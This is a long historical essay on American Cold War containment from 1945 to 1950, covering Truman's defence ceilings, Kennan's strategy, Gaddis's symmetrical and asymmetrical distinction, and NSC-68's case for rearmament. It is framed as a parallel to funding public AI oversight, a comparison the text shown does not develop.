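# Expanding Means or Trimming Commitments: Cold War Containment and the Choice Facing AI Oversight

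## Containment and the gap between promises and means, 1945 to 1950

From 1947, the United States followed a policy of containment, which meant blocking Soviet expansion without war until Soviet behaviour changed. To carry it out, American governments promised money, arms and eventually military protection to countries the United States had never before committed to defend in peacetime. President Harry Truman made the first of these promises while holding the armed forces to a budget that his military chiefs thought too small, and American policymakers kept arguing about the mismatch between promises and means for the rest of the Cold War. Public bodies that have promised to test and inspect developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice between finding the money to keep their promises and promising less.

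### From the Long Telegram to the North Atlantic Treaty

The United States had more than 12 million people in uniform at the end of the Second World War and fewer than 1.6 million by the end of June 1947. According to *The Formative Years*, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's official history of 1947 to 1950, the Army had 91 combat-ready divisions at the Japanese surrender and 10 understrength ones less than two years later. Voters wanted the soldiers home, and Truman wanted a balanced budget. In 1946 he limited the Army and Navy to a third of expected government income. For later years he adopted the "remainder method", which started from a ceiling for the whole government, subtracted the estimates for everything else, and left the armed forces the rest, regardless of what American foreign policy required.

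Relations with Moscow were meanwhile getting worse. On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy there, sent Washington a cable of some 8,000 words, now known as the Long Telegram. In the passage reproduced in Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, he argued that Soviet power did not respond to reason but was "highly sensitive to logic of force". He thought it usually withdrew when it met strong resistance, so an opponent that had enough force and was clearly ready to use it would rarely need to do so.

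The policy got its name the following year, when Kennan (1947), in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article signed "X", called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He thought that if the West frustrated Soviet ambitions for long enough, the Soviet system would either mellow or break up. He also recommended "counterforce" at constantly shifting geographical and political points, without defining the word. Many readers took him to mean soldiers, though Kennan insisted in his memoirs that he had meant political resistance. Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, ranks the article among the most controversial documents of the Cold War. The ambiguity affected the policy's cost, because political resistance might need little more than loans and diplomacy, whereas military counterforce would need forces ready wherever the Soviet Union might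 press.

By the time the article appeared, Truman had already begun to act. On 21 February 1947 a British diplomat told the State Department in two notes that Britain was close to bankruptcy and would have to end its security commitments to Greece, where communist guerrillas were gaining ground, and to Turkey, which was under Soviet pressure to give up territorial rights. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for $400 million in economic and military aid to the two countries and declared that the United States should "support free peoples who are resisting attempted subjugation", a statement that became known as the Truman Doctrine. Kennan and many of his State Department colleagues disliked the doctrine because it had no geographical limit and, taken literally, could draw the country into an endless series of open-ended commitments.

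Secretary of State George Marshall was more guarded in June 1947, when he offered to help rebuild the European economies without mentioning the Soviet Union. The Marshall Plan, at an estimated $17 billion over five years, was far larger than the aid to Greece and Turkey. Industrial output in most of Europe had climbed to 83 percent of its 1938 level by the end of 1946 but then slipped back to 78 percent, and communist parties had taken nearly a third of the vote in France and Italy. The plan addressed the conditions that had won them those votes, which is close to what Kennan, who had overseen the planning, later said he had meant by containment.

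Military protection came last. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and the Western powers supplied them by air. In April 1949 the United States joined Canada and its European allies in the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO. The members promised to defend any member attacked within the treaty area.

A *commitment* here is something a government has promised, by treaty, law or public statement, to defend or enforce. Truman's speech to Congress created a loose commitment, and the North Atlantic Treaty created a firm one. *Means* are the money, people, forces, knowledge and powers available to honour commitments. The *gap* is how far the means fall short of what the commitments require.

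### Truman's ceiling

Congress gave the job of watching that gap to the National Security Council (NSC), which it created in the National Security Act of July 1947. In the council, the president meets the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials. *NSC-68*, a collection of documents from the period (Drew, 1994), quotes the council's duty to appraise the country's "objectives, commitments and risks" in relation to its actual and potential military power. The council numbered its papers, adding a second number after a stroke for later papers in the same series. NSC 20/4, which Truman approved in November 1948 as his guidance on the Soviet Union, grew out of NSC 20, a paper from that July. The best known of the council's papers is NSC-68, the report of April 1950 that argued for rapid rearmament.

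Truman had little use for the National Security Council, and attended only 12 of its 51 meetings before the Korean War. In July 1948 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked the council for roughly the appraisal described in the law that created it, and told Truman that budget decisions should rest on the result. Truman agreed to the study but refused to base the budget on it. He replied that Forrestal's responsibility was to get the Army, Navy and Air Force together and fit a programme into their existing budget limits.

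He set those limits a few days later. For fiscal year 1950, which ran from July 1949 to June 1950, the military could plan on $15 billion, or about $14.4 billion after the purchase of strategic materials. The services together wanted almost $29 billion. A committee of their budget officers spent seven weeks cutting the requests to $23.6 billion, which they considered the cost of the forces in the current emergency war plan. They also calculated that, with prices rising, just keeping the existing forces at the same size and readiness would cost $18.6 billion. In December, Forrestal proposed a compromise of $16.9 billion, which Truman refused.

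The ceiling fell the following year. Truman's budget officials now feared a recession and forecast federal deficits of $4 billion to $8 billion in each of the next four years. On 1 July 1949, he told the military chiefs that they would have $13 billion for fiscal year 1951. That figure limited new authority to spend. His budget message of January 1950 forecast actual spending on all national defence at $13.5 billion and expected it to stay near that level for the next few years (Truman Library, 1950). Truman chose this level deliberately. He wanted forces "at a level which can be sustained over a period of years", already expected a deficit of $5.1 billion, and regarded a sound economy as part of the country's security. The planned sums were not low by recent standards, as military spending had been $10.9 billion in fiscal year 1948 and $11.9 billion the year after (U.S. Naval Institute,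 1962).

The war plans show that even the larger sums the services requested fell far short of his commitments. In the emergency plan of May 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, assumed that the Soviet Union would take most of Western Europe and the Middle East early in a war. They thought a ground offensive to win the territory back would need at least a year of preparation. In the meantime American bombers would attack the Soviet homeland from Britain, Okinawa and the Cairo–Suez area. The budget officers had priced the forces for this plan, so their $23.6 billion would have paid for a war that began with the loss of Western Europe. In January 1949 the Chiefs approved a successor with essentially the same tasks and an added list of atomic targets. Three months later the United States signed a treaty to defend many of the countries that its planners expected to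 lose.

Two events later in 1949 widened the gap without any change in the budget. In late August the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than American experts had predicted. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, relates that Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal, preferred for a while to believe that there had been a laboratory accident instead. The test mattered because American war plans relied on atomic superiority to make up for the lack of troops. General James Burns, Johnson's own representative in the policy review that followed, warned him that if that superiority disappeared, Western Europe might look for safety in neutrality. Then in October Mao Zedong's Communists, having defeated the Nationalist government, proclaimed the People's Republic of China. The most populous country in the world, until recently an American ally, was now under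 communist rule, and the United States had more places in Asia that it might have to think about defending.

Truman ordered the review on 31 January 1950, along with work on a hydrogen bomb. It fell largely to Paul Nitze, who had just succeeded Kennan as head of the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's office for long-range policy. In a 1993 lecture that Drew reprints, Nitze recalled that he had expected the commitments to roughly triple the military budget, to about $40 billion a year for four or five years. The figure appears nowhere in NSC-68, the report that came out of the review, because Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle its policy before it discussed the price. Nitze was speaking more than forty years later, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense history gives a similar range, $35 billion to $40 billion, for the drafters' preliminary calculations.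 In January 1950 Truman planned to spend $42.4 billion on the entire federal government, and in February Johnson was telling the services to assume another $13 billion military budget for fiscal year 1952.

| Annual sum | What it represented |
|---|---|
| $13.0 billion | Truman's ceiling for fiscal year 1951 |
| $14.4 billion | Truman's ceiling for fiscal year 1950 |
| $16.9 billion | Forrestal's compromise for fiscal year 1950 |
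| $18.6 billion | Keeping existing forces as they were, fiscal year 1950 |
| $23.6 billion | Forces for the emergency war plan, fiscal year 1950 |
| $29 billion | The services' own first requests, fiscal year 1950 |
| About $40 billion | Nitze's private estimate for the years after 1950 |

The larger sums are estimates by people who stood to gain from them or who held a particular view of the danger. Each service was competing with the other two for money. Intelligence officers credited the Soviet Union with 175 combat-ready divisions and later learned that only about a third were at full strength. Kennan doubted in 1948 that Moscow was planning a war of aggression, and Truman based his budgets on the assumption that there would be no war. Even after NSC-68, the Pentagon priced the Joint Chiefs' force goals at about $27 billion for the first year, well short of Nitze's figure. The $18.6 billion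 figure is the hardest to dismiss because it was the price of forces that already existed, though the country may not have needed all of them. It seems to me hard to deny that there was a gap by 1949, but its size depended on how likely one thought a Soviet attack was, which budget offices could not settle.

### Three ways to close a gap

A government whose commitments exceed its means can raise its means to match. Nitze wanted this in 1950, which required higher taxes, larger deficits or fewer domestic programmes.

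A government can also give up or narrow some of its commitments, which is *trimming*. General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, proposed a partial version in October 1948, when the Joint Chiefs were trying to get the budget below $23.6 billion. He suggested deleting all air, sea and ground operations in the eastern Mediterranean from the war plan, which would have saved about $6.5 billion. The admirals, whose carriers would also have been cut, objected strenuously. The proposal would have trimmed a military plan but not Truman's public promise to Greece and Turkey, both on that sea. The budget would have been closer to balance, but the promise would have had less military support.

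The remaining course is *substitution*, which means keeping the commitments but backing them with something cheaper, such as a threat. Dwight Eisenhower, the wartime commander who was presiding over the Joint Chiefs in the first half of 1949, recommended it to Johnson that July. He would have preferred a larger budget. But he wrote that the planned funds had shrunk so far that greater reliance on strategic air power was unavoidable, and that Johnson should put more of what was left into the ability to launch a bombing offensive "on a moment's notice". Bombers with atomic weapons cost much less than the divisions needed to hold Western Europe. As president, Eisenhower based his 1953 defence policy, the New Look, on the same reasoning.

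Truman did some of this and also accepted part of the gap. When the NSC considered the $13 billion ceiling in the autumn of 1949, the Joint Chiefs warned that lower spending would mean "less effective implementation of existing policies involving military commitments". The Chiefs did not ask Truman to revise those policies, and he kept the ceiling.

Most discussion of containment recognises only two positions, spending more or accepting limits. The American historian John Lewis Gaddis gave this contrast its standard form in *Strategies of Containment* (1982, revised 2005), where he distinguished symmetrical containment, which answers each challenge at its own level, from asymmetrical containment, which chooses where and how to respond. Trimming and substitution both accept limits, and they can look identical in a budget because both hold spending down, but they affect allies very differently.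 An ally that loses a guarantee through trimming can at least look for protection elsewhere. Under substitution the guarantee remains in force, and its worth depends on whether the adversary believes that the United States would carry out the threat behind it.

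## Symmetrical and asymmetrical containment: Gaddis's distinction

Gaddis wrote *Strategies of Containment* in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when nobody knew how the Cold War would end. Vietnam had been a disaster for the United States, and détente, the easing of tension with Moscow that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had pursued from 1969, was breaking down. Kennan and Nitze were still quarrelling over what containment meant. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Gaddis was sure that this climate had led him to see more discontinuity than consistency in American policy, and to describe it as oscillating between two kinds of containment. He judged each administration by how well it connected its objectives to its resources, as Joshua Dryden notes in his *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of the revised edition. Forrestal had raised much the same problem with Truman in 1948.

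### What the two terms mean

An *asymmetrical response* is an answer to a challenge at a time, in a place and by a method of one's own choosing, so as to use limited means well. Gaddis adapted the phrase about choosing from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. Dickinson College's *Why did George Kennan have doubts about the Truman administration's containment policies*, a page for history students, reproduces another version from Gaddis's book, in which the term means "applying one's own strengths against adversary weaknesses" instead of trying to match everything the adversary can do. The Dulles version is about being free to choose the contest. That freedom helps little if a government chooses badly, so it also needs the book's guidance on what to choose.

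The point of choosing is to keep the initiative. In the Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis named three things over which a government tries to keep it: the terrain of the contest, the means both sides use, and the balance of costs and benefits.

Terrain can be a country or a field of competition such as trade or arms control. Control over the means matters even where the adversary has fixed the terrain. When Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, the Western powers could not move the contest elsewhere without losing the city, but they could fly supplies over the blockade instead of fighting their way in by road. The balance of costs and benefits depends largely on control over terrain and means. A government that has to answer every move spends money when its adversary chooses, and a cheap move, such as arming a guerrilla band, may force it to send an army.

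A *symmetrical response* meets a challenge where it occurs and at its own level, which requires means that can grow. Gaddis thought its advocates wanted to repair two weaknesses in the asymmetrical kind. First, a government that concentrates on its *vital interests*, the places whose loss would endanger its security, neglects its *peripheral interests*, the places whose loss it could bear. But a peripheral place can become vital very quickly, as South Korea did when North Korea invaded it in June 1950. Second, the government may then have no suitable way to respond. If it has saved money on infantry and relied on bombers, a limited invasion forces it to choose between a nuclear attack and letting the invader keep the territory.

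Nitze's committee used NSC-68 to address both weaknesses. It refused to regard any part of the world as peripheral and asked for forces that could respond anywhere and by any means. President John Kennedy, who promised in his inaugural address that Americans would "pay any price, bear any burden", took up the same aim in 1961 under the name *flexible response*. He wanted the United States to be able to meet aggression in whatever form it came, without backing down or escalating dangerously.

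Gaddis thought that the symmetrical strategists lost the initiative as a result. In Vietnam the United States resisted both escalation and withdrawal, and he thought this let the North Vietnamese government control the nature and extent of the fighting at every stage.

Military writers use "symmetrical" and "asymmetrical" slightly differently. In *Strategic Opposites*, a chapter of a U.S. Marine Corps manual on strategy, a symmetrical strategy tries to overmatch the enemy strength for strength, and an asymmetrical one sets one category of means against another, preferably where the enemy cannot reply in kind. The chapter compares the two sides as a whole, whereas Gaddis compared a response with the challenge that provoked it, so the same policy can be classified differently. *Strategic Opposites* calls Eisenhower's nuclear threat asymmetrical in military terms but finds his strategy as a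 whole broadly similar to the Soviet one, because both governments relied mainly on *deterrence*, or discouraging an attack by threatening a response. According to the chapter, most real strategies mix the two kinds, and the overall balance is often hard to determine.

### Expandable means and matched responses

Gaddis's distinction involves two separate questions, whether a government thinks its means can expand and whether it matches its response to the challenge. In his account, the answers go together. He wrote that all the asymmetrical strategies assumed limited and fairly inelastic means, so policymakers had to fit the country's interests to its capabilities. The symmetrical strategists believed that the economy could supply whatever the danger required.

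Gaddis later added a third element, the perception of threat, in a passage quoted in *Book Analysis of Containing the Soviet Union* (Merritt, 1988), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college. When American policymakers thought that their means could expand, they tended to define the country's interests more broadly and therefore perceived more threats. When they thought their means were limited, they had to separate vital interests from peripheral ones, and they took a "somewhat less apocalyptic" view of the danger. If Gaddis was right, an official's estimate of the Soviet threat depended partly on how much he thought the country could spend. That would be a reason to distrust both the large estimates of the gap in 1949 and Truman's confidence that there would be no war.

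Asking the two questions separately gives four possible positions, and the six strategies that Gaddis described fall into three of them.

| | Response matched to the challenge | Response of one's own choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Means thought expandable** | NSC-68 (1950 to 1953); flexible response (1961 to 1969) | Reagan (1981 to 1989) |
| **Means thought limited** | None | Kennan (1947 to 1949); New Look (1953 to 1961); détente (1969 to 1979) |

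Eisenhower and Dulles were asymmetrical strategists because they implied that they would answer limited aggression in one place with action in other places and by other means, including nuclear weapons, alliances, psychological warfare and covert action. Nixon and Kissinger relied on *linkage*, tying progress on one subject to Soviet behaviour on another. They opened relations with China, negotiated with Moscow over arms, and at least implied that economic help would follow if the Soviet Union showed restraint abroad. President Ronald Reagan raised the defence budget considerably but still chose where and how to compete, which makes him the obvious test of the pattern.

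The answers usually come in pairs because a symmetrical strategy depends on expandable means. A government cannot meet every challenge at its own level unless its means can grow. But a government with expandable means can choose either strategy. It can match its adversary everywhere, or it can spend the extra money on a contest that suits it better.

The same reasoning explains why none of the six strategies combines limited means with matched responses. A president who thought his means were fixed but still undertook to meet every challenge would have no plan for closing the gap between the two. Taken literally, the Truman Doctrine would have put Truman near that position in the late 1940s, given his $13 billion ceiling. But he did not try to carry it out literally, and for about two years his policy was much closer to Kennan's advice.

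### Kennan's strategy, 1947 to 1949

Kennan thought industrialised states held the key to power in the modern world. Gaddis points out in *Grand strategies in the Cold War* that Marx, Lenin and Stalin had thought so too. But Kennan believed the Soviet system had more serious internal contradictions than capitalism. Its rulers had never risked a free multiparty election, and multinational empires tended to over-expand, provoke resistance and break apart. If the United States and its allies could keep the remaining industrial centres out of Stalin's hands and recover some confidence in their own institutions, later Soviet leaders would find it hard to keep believing that history was on their side.

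Officials in Washington, London and Paris saw the immediate danger in Europe as political. They feared that war-weary voters, remembering how capitalism and democracy had failed before the war, would put their own Communist parties into power. Few expected a Soviet attack. NSC 20/4 contained a similar diagnosis, which Nitze's committee repeated in the text of NSC-68 that Drew reprints. According to both documents, the Soviet Union was waging political, economic and psychological warfare that could weaken the United States without a war if it met too little resistance.

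If the United States had answered Soviet power in kind, it would have raised divisions to face the Red Army and perhaps organised a rival to the Communist parties in each country. The Marshall Plan, which Gaddis treats as containment put into practice, instead supplied money for rebuilding, which the United States had in unusual quantity because its economy had doubled in size during a war that devastated most others, including the Soviet one. The plan also exploited a weakness in Stalin's thinking, his expectation that capitalist states would fall out and eventually go to war with one another. The governments that took the money agreed to put the common work of reconstruction ahead of their old rivalries, and to include the western parts of Germany in it.

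Stalin had not prepared for this, and his responses made matters worse. He authorised a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, denounced the Yugoslav Communists for insubordination and blockaded West Berlin. The coup and the blockade helped secure American public support for the Marshall Plan, hastened the creation of a West German state and led other European democracies to ask for a military alliance with the United States. During those months the Soviet Union was reacting to American moves, so the United States held the initiative in roughly the sense Gaddis meant.

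The aid was cheap compared with the alternative. The Marshall Plan cost an estimated $17 billion over several years, little more than the roughly $14.6 billion by which the services' first requests for fiscal year 1950 alone exceeded Truman's ceiling. But the comparison is fair only if Kennan had identified the right danger, because economic aid would have done little to stop the Red Army if Stalin had decided to use it.

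Kennan also favoured Western Europe and Japan over other regions, and was prepared to accept the loss of China. The United States adopted similar priorities in 1948. In the Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis describes the policy towards areas outside Europe, such as China, as "resigned, if not benign, neglect". At the end of 1949 Kennan argued that Mao's victory had not significantly shifted the world balance of power. He doubted that Mao would obey Stalin, and he thought China was so large that it would swallow up any outside power that tried to govern it.

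Kennan had in mind the precedent of Josip Broz Tito, the Communist leader of Yugoslavia, who had defied Stalin and survived with discreet American help. According to *The Two Faces of American Diplomacy*, Gewen's review of Gaddis's first edition, Kennan saw Titoism as a sign of what was to come in the Communist world. He was willing, in some circumstances, to tolerate the spread of communism because he expected independent Communist centres to break up the Soviet empire. Events slowly bore him out. China's entry into the Korean War against the United States ended any hope in Washington that Mao would become another Tito, but by the end of the 1960s Mao was preparing for war with the Soviet Union.

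Truman followed this strategy only in part. The Dickinson College page lists the NATO alliance and the hydrogen bomb among his policies, neither of which appears among Kennan's aims of restoring the balance of power, exploiting tensions between Communists and modifying Soviet behaviour over time. Kennan also made exceptions. Merritt reports that in 1947 he agreed to the defence of Greece, which was not an industrial centre, because its loss could have devastating psychological effects in places that did matter, such as Western Europe and Japan. Once psychological effects counted, it became hard to say which places were peripheral, because a defeat anywhere might frighten people in those regions.

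Kennan compared containment to walking a tightrope, an economical way to cross an abyss as long as one did not look down. He expected the Soviet system to take ten or fifteen years to change, but he had fewer than three. After the shocks of 1949 he advised the government to stay calm and carry on in Europe and Japan, but Truman, under pressure from Congress, chose the hydrogen bomb and the review that became NSC-68. In the chapter on grand strategies, Gaddis attributes the failure to psychology, because the policy required self-confidence, which is an emotion, and Kennan hoped to produce it by rational argument. This seems a more serious criticism than the charge that he left China undefended. He may well have been right about China's effect on the balance of power, but the policy depended on the public and Congress continuing to agree with him.

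### Weakness, trimming and substitution

A government may respond differently from its adversary because it has no choice. *Asymmetry and U.S. Military Strategy* defines strategic asymmetry as using some difference between the two sides to gain an advantage. A government that responds differently out of weakness gains no such advantage. The Joint Chiefs' emergency plan of May 1948 began with the loss of most of Western Europe, which reflected considerable weakness rather than a preferred method. The U.S. Marine Corps manual distinguishes *strategy by intent*, which planners choose after considering their options, from *strategy by default*, which circumstances or unexamined assumptions dictate.

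One way to tell them apart is to ask what the government would do with more money. The Joint Chiefs would have used it to hold more of Europe. Kennan thought that China was not worth a large American effort and might in time quarrel with Moscow, and both reasons would have applied under a bigger budget. Still, "resigned" is a fair word for the policy, because Kennan's judgement that China did not matter much is hard to separate from the difficulty of doing anything about China.

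Trimming, which closes a gap by giving up or narrowing commitments, is easy to confuse with asymmetry because both can involve leaving places alone. In Merritt's paraphrase of the book, a government makes an asymmetrical response only when it considers the threatened interest vital, the conditions favourable and the means available. That fits Kennan's attitude to China well enough, but it fits the New Look poorly, since Eisenhower kept his commitments and threatened to answer limited attacks with nuclear weapons. A government that chooses where to resist is also choosing what to promise, but it can change how it resists and keep every promise. Between 1947 and 1949 the United States considerably expanded its commitments in Europe while it was giving up on China.

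A government responds asymmetrically when it keeps a commitment but backs it with something cheaper, such as a nuclear threat in place of divisions. Such substitution is only one kind of asymmetry. The Marshall Plan was meant to remove the poverty and loss of confidence that officials actually feared, not to replace an army at lower cost. Its loans, food and machinery would help a French or Italian factory whether or not Stalin believed what the Americans told him, while a nuclear threat would work only if he believed it.

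The Marine Corps writers make a related distinction between two kinds of deterrence. *Deterrence by denial* persuades an adversary that an attack would fail. *Deterrence by reprisal* concedes that he could take what he wants but persuades him that the harm from retaliation would outweigh the gain. They regard denial as symmetrical in conception and reprisal as asymmetrical, and note that even successful retaliation may come too late to prevent serious damage. Kennan and Eisenhower share a box in the table, but they ran different risks. If Kennan had misjudged the Soviet danger, Western Europe would have had prosperous factories but too few soldiers. Eisenhower could have judged the danger correctly and still failed because nobody believed his threat to retaliate.

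### What Gaddis claimed for the distinction

The first edition of *Strategies of Containment* ended with a short epilogue on President Jimmy Carter, and readers often asked Gaddis whether Reagan had disproved the book. He replied in the Hoover Institution essay that the distinction was "never a theory of grand strategy" for use against any adversary. He had meant it only as a generalisation about a particular set of American administrations, and Reagan and his advisers had departed from that pattern. He thought the book still held up reasonably well as a history of containment, but he advised against using it as a blueprint.

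This is a reasonable answer about Reagan, since events in 1981 cannot make a description of strategy from Truman to President Gerald Ford wrong. But the answer limits what anyone can infer from the pattern. The first edition covered five strategies, all from one country and one conflict, and in all five the belief about means went with the expected kind of response. Five cases are too few to establish that the belief caused the choice, particularly when the two did not go together under Reagan.

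Gaddis has not always been so modest about the pattern. He has stated that policymakers who think their means can expand tend to broaden their interests and then see more threats, which reads like a causal claim. He also drew advice from the pattern, and according to Gewen he ended the first edition by recommending a blend of the best in Kennan's approach and Nitze's. Gewen thought this would be hard to do, and suspected that the dilemmas Gaddis had described were inherent in any foreign policy. He would have preferred the book to end without a solution, because there might not be one.

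## Means that can grow: the argument of NSC-68

Nitze's committee of State and Defense Department officials first met on 8 February 1950 and circulated a draft about two weeks later. Truman received the finished report, which was more than sixty pages long, on 7 April. The committee argued that the United States was in much greater danger than Truman's $13.5 billion defence budget allowed for, and that the country could afford to spend far more. The government kept the text secret until 1975.

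### The Soviet aim and the American shortfall

The committee began by arguing, in the text that Drew reprints, that Soviet leaders wanted above all to keep absolute power at home and in the countries they already controlled. But it thought they could never feel secure while free societies existed, because their own subjects might prefer to live in one. They would therefore have to keep extending their authority until nobody could effectively oppose them, and they would treat the United States, their strongest opponent, as their main enemy. The committee called this the Kremlin's "fundamental design".

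If the hostility came from the Soviet system itself, settling particular quarrels would not end it. The committee expected no lasting relief until that system changed. It also saw little use in negotiating a general settlement before the West had rearmed, since the terms would reflect the existing balance of strength. It did not predict a war on any particular date. It thought Soviet leaders were cautious, sought the largest gains at the smallest risk, and held back from war only out of practical calculation.

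The committee thought that calculation was beginning to favour Moscow. The Joint Chiefs still believed that the Soviet Union could overrun most of Western Europe in a war. The United States could reply with a powerful atomic attack, but the committee doubted that even a completely successful one would make Moscow ask for terms or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

The American lead in atomic weapons was also shrinking. Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954. Planners assumed that roughly half would reach their targets, and that 100 bombs on American targets would seriously damage the country. A government facing that prospect would hesitate to start an atomic war over Berlin or Greece. Truman had been relying on bombers in place of divisions, and the committee warned that this substitute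 would be worth less every year. In his 1993 lecture, Nitze said the study had projected that the net benefit of American nuclear forces would decline towards zero in the long run.

The committee therefore found a "sharp and growing disparity" between American capabilities and what the country needed to defend its vital interests and take the initiative in the cold war. Without superior military strength, it wrote, containment was "no more than a policy of bluff". The United States and its allies lacked the forces to stop a Soviet move locally, so each time they would have to accept the loss or threaten a world war for which they were not ready. Neither choice would reassure the West Europeans, for whom a world war would begin with Soviet occupation, and the committee feared they would drift into neutrality.

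### Why isolation would not close the gap

The committee considered four courses of action. The United States could continue its current policies and programmes, withdraw to the Western Hemisphere, attack the Soviet Union, or rapidly build up the strength of the non-communist world. The committee thought that continuing as before would lead to withdrawal anyway, because the United States would give up one position after another under pressure.

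Some Americans argued for war with the Soviet Union because they believed a democracy could mobilise its resources only in wartime. NSC-68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but rejected an attack because atomic bombing alone would probably not force a surrender, Soviet troops could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

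The committee rejected isolation, the most extreme form of trimming. It admitted that isolation was attractive, because the United States would seem to bring its commitments and capabilities into line by giving up its overseas commitments and spending the existing budget on its own defence. But it argued that this overlooked "the relativity of capabilities", meaning that a country's means count for more or less depending on what its adversary has. If the United States left Western Europe, it would lose its allies' resources and the Soviet Union would probably acquire them.

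The committee's economic statistics, mostly for 1948 and 1949, show how this would work. The last column adds the European members of NATO to the Soviet Union and its satellites.

| | United States alone | United States and European allies | Soviet bloc | Soviet bloc with those allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (billions of dollars) | 250 | 334 | 86 | 170 |
| Population (millions) | 149 | 322 | 273 | 446 |
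| Steel (millions of tons) | 80 | 112 | 31 | 63 |
| Coal (millions of tons) | 582 | 888 | 338 | 644 |

If the allies' output passed to the Soviet bloc, the Western lead in output would fall from $248 billion to $80 billion. The drop is twice the $84 billion that the allies produced, because one side would lose that output and the other would gain it. If the enlarged bloc devoted the same share of output to defence as the Soviet Union already did, it would spend about $23 billion a year on arms, against roughly $16 billion for the United States. To keep its relative position, the United States would have to spend more after trimming its commitments than before.

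The figures do not support the committee's claim that the Soviet Union would acquire a potential far superior to the American one. Even with Western Europe, the Soviet bloc would have produced about a third less than the United States. The claim depends on the Soviet Union also taking most of the rest of Europe and Asia, and then developing what it had taken. Conquered industries might also have produced much less under occupation, particularly after a war.

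The argument is strong for Western Europe, but much weaker for places with few resources that an adversary could use. Soviet control of Greece or South Korea would have added very little to any row of the table. Kennan had proposed holding the industrial centres and tolerating some losses elsewhere, but this middle course is not one of the four. Nitze's committee ruled it out indirectly, by asserting that under current conditions a defeat of free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere. It cited Czechoslovakia, where the Communists had taken full control in 1948. The committee conceded that the country's resources had already been at Soviet disposal, but thought the loss of its institutions had been more damaging than the material loss.

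The case against trimming commitments rests on two claims. The first is about resources, and readers can check it against production figures. The second is about morale and example, and it applies to every country, however poor. A reader who accepts only the first can agree that leaving Western Europe would have been a disaster and still favour trimming in most of Asia.

Thompson complained of similarly loose reasoning in *Draft report to the President and the State–Defense Staff study*, a memorandum to Acheson from the State Department's European bureau. He agreed with most of the analysis but thought that the conclusions did not seem to follow logically from it, and that it did not directly support some of the most important suggestions.

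### Paying for the build-up out of growth

Truman's remainder method had started from a ceiling on federal spending, whereas the committee started from what the economy could produce. It put the American military budget at 6 to 7 percent of national output, against 13.8 percent in the Soviet Union and 4.8 percent among the European allies. The Soviet Union was already putting nearly 40 percent of its resources into arms and investment, and the committee thought it could not go much above 50 percent even in an emergency. The United States was putting only about 20 percent of its resources into the same purposes. The committee estimated that in an emergency the country could devote more than 50 percent to military purposes and foreign aid, five or six times what it was then devoting to them.

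The last figure, 50 percent, is doubtful. Leon Keyserling, the chairman of Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, put the peak burden of the Second World War at about 42 percent of national output. In a later passage, the committee's 50 percent seems to include investment as well, which is more believable. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because Nitze's private estimate was $40 billion a year, about 13 percent of a $300 billion economy and roughly the share the Soviet Union was already spending.

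The committee expected annual output to reach $300 billion soon. Output had been about $255 billion and falling in 1949, and about 4.75 million Americans were unemployed in March 1950. Putting them and the idle factories back to work would add some $45 billion a year. Tripling the military budget from $13 billion to $40 billion would take $27 billion of that, leaving $18 billion for other uses. The committee described this as "siphoning off" part of the yearly increase in output, and thought living standards need not fall.

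The precedent was the Second World War. The committee noted that between 1939 and 1944 American consumer spending rose by about a fifth after adjusting for inflation, while the government's use of resources grew by $60 billion to $65 billion. But in 1939 the country was still coming out of the Depression, with far more idle workers and factories than in 1950. Once an economy's idle workers have jobs, a larger military budget has to come from ordinary growth or from what people would otherwise have consumed.

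The committee wrote only that the programme "might not" lower the standard of living. It listed higher taxes and cuts in other federal programmes among the probable measures, and warned that Americans would have to make large sacrifices.

Nitze had discussed the question with Keyserling, who agreed that the country could sustain a $40 billion defence budget if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials, though he would have preferred to spend the money on domestic programmes. A personal blog post, *dynamic scouring ii cold war hot planet* (2015), reports that Keyserling claimed to have given Nitze the idea of siphoning off growth, but the post is weak evidence. If the claim is true, Keyserling was helping to judge his own argument when Truman, who would not have known of his part in the report, asked the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, among others, for advice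 on its economic effects.

Acheson had left the price out of the report so that the government would settle its policy first. He also wanted the report to persuade, and wrote in his memoirs that it was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials so that the president could make a decision and see it carried out. Nitze disagreed that the report was advocacy, but at a committee meeting in March 1950 he had described one of its aims as producing "a gospel which lends itself to preaching".

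Leaving the price until later was defensible, because officials who think first about price may never ask what they need. Nitze recalled that Johnson had drummed the $13 billion ceiling into the senior officers so thoroughly that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. At first they wanted a few more air groups and ships and a couple of extra divisions. General Truman Landon, who represented the Joint Chiefs, accepted only after long discussion that the committee was reviewing the whole of national policy. But a report without prices could not help President Truman decide whether the danger justified the cost, which was the first question he asked.

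### From April to December 1950

Johnson, who saw the study as a conspiracy to break his spending ceiling, had refused to sit through a briefing on it in March. He signed the report anyway, because Acheson, the three service secretaries and all the Joint Chiefs had already endorsed it. Rather than sign it, Truman referred it to the National Security Council on 12 April, asked for a clearer account of the programmes and their probable cost, and ordered that existing programmes not be delayed in the meantime.

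A new committee began estimating the costs on 2 May, aiming to finish by 1 August. The National Security Resources Board's *Comments on NSC/68 Programs* gave a first approximation, which was incomplete because some departments had not yet sent their estimates. Many officials opposed the level of spending that NSC-68 seemed to require, and their opposition eased only after North Korea invaded South Korea in late June.

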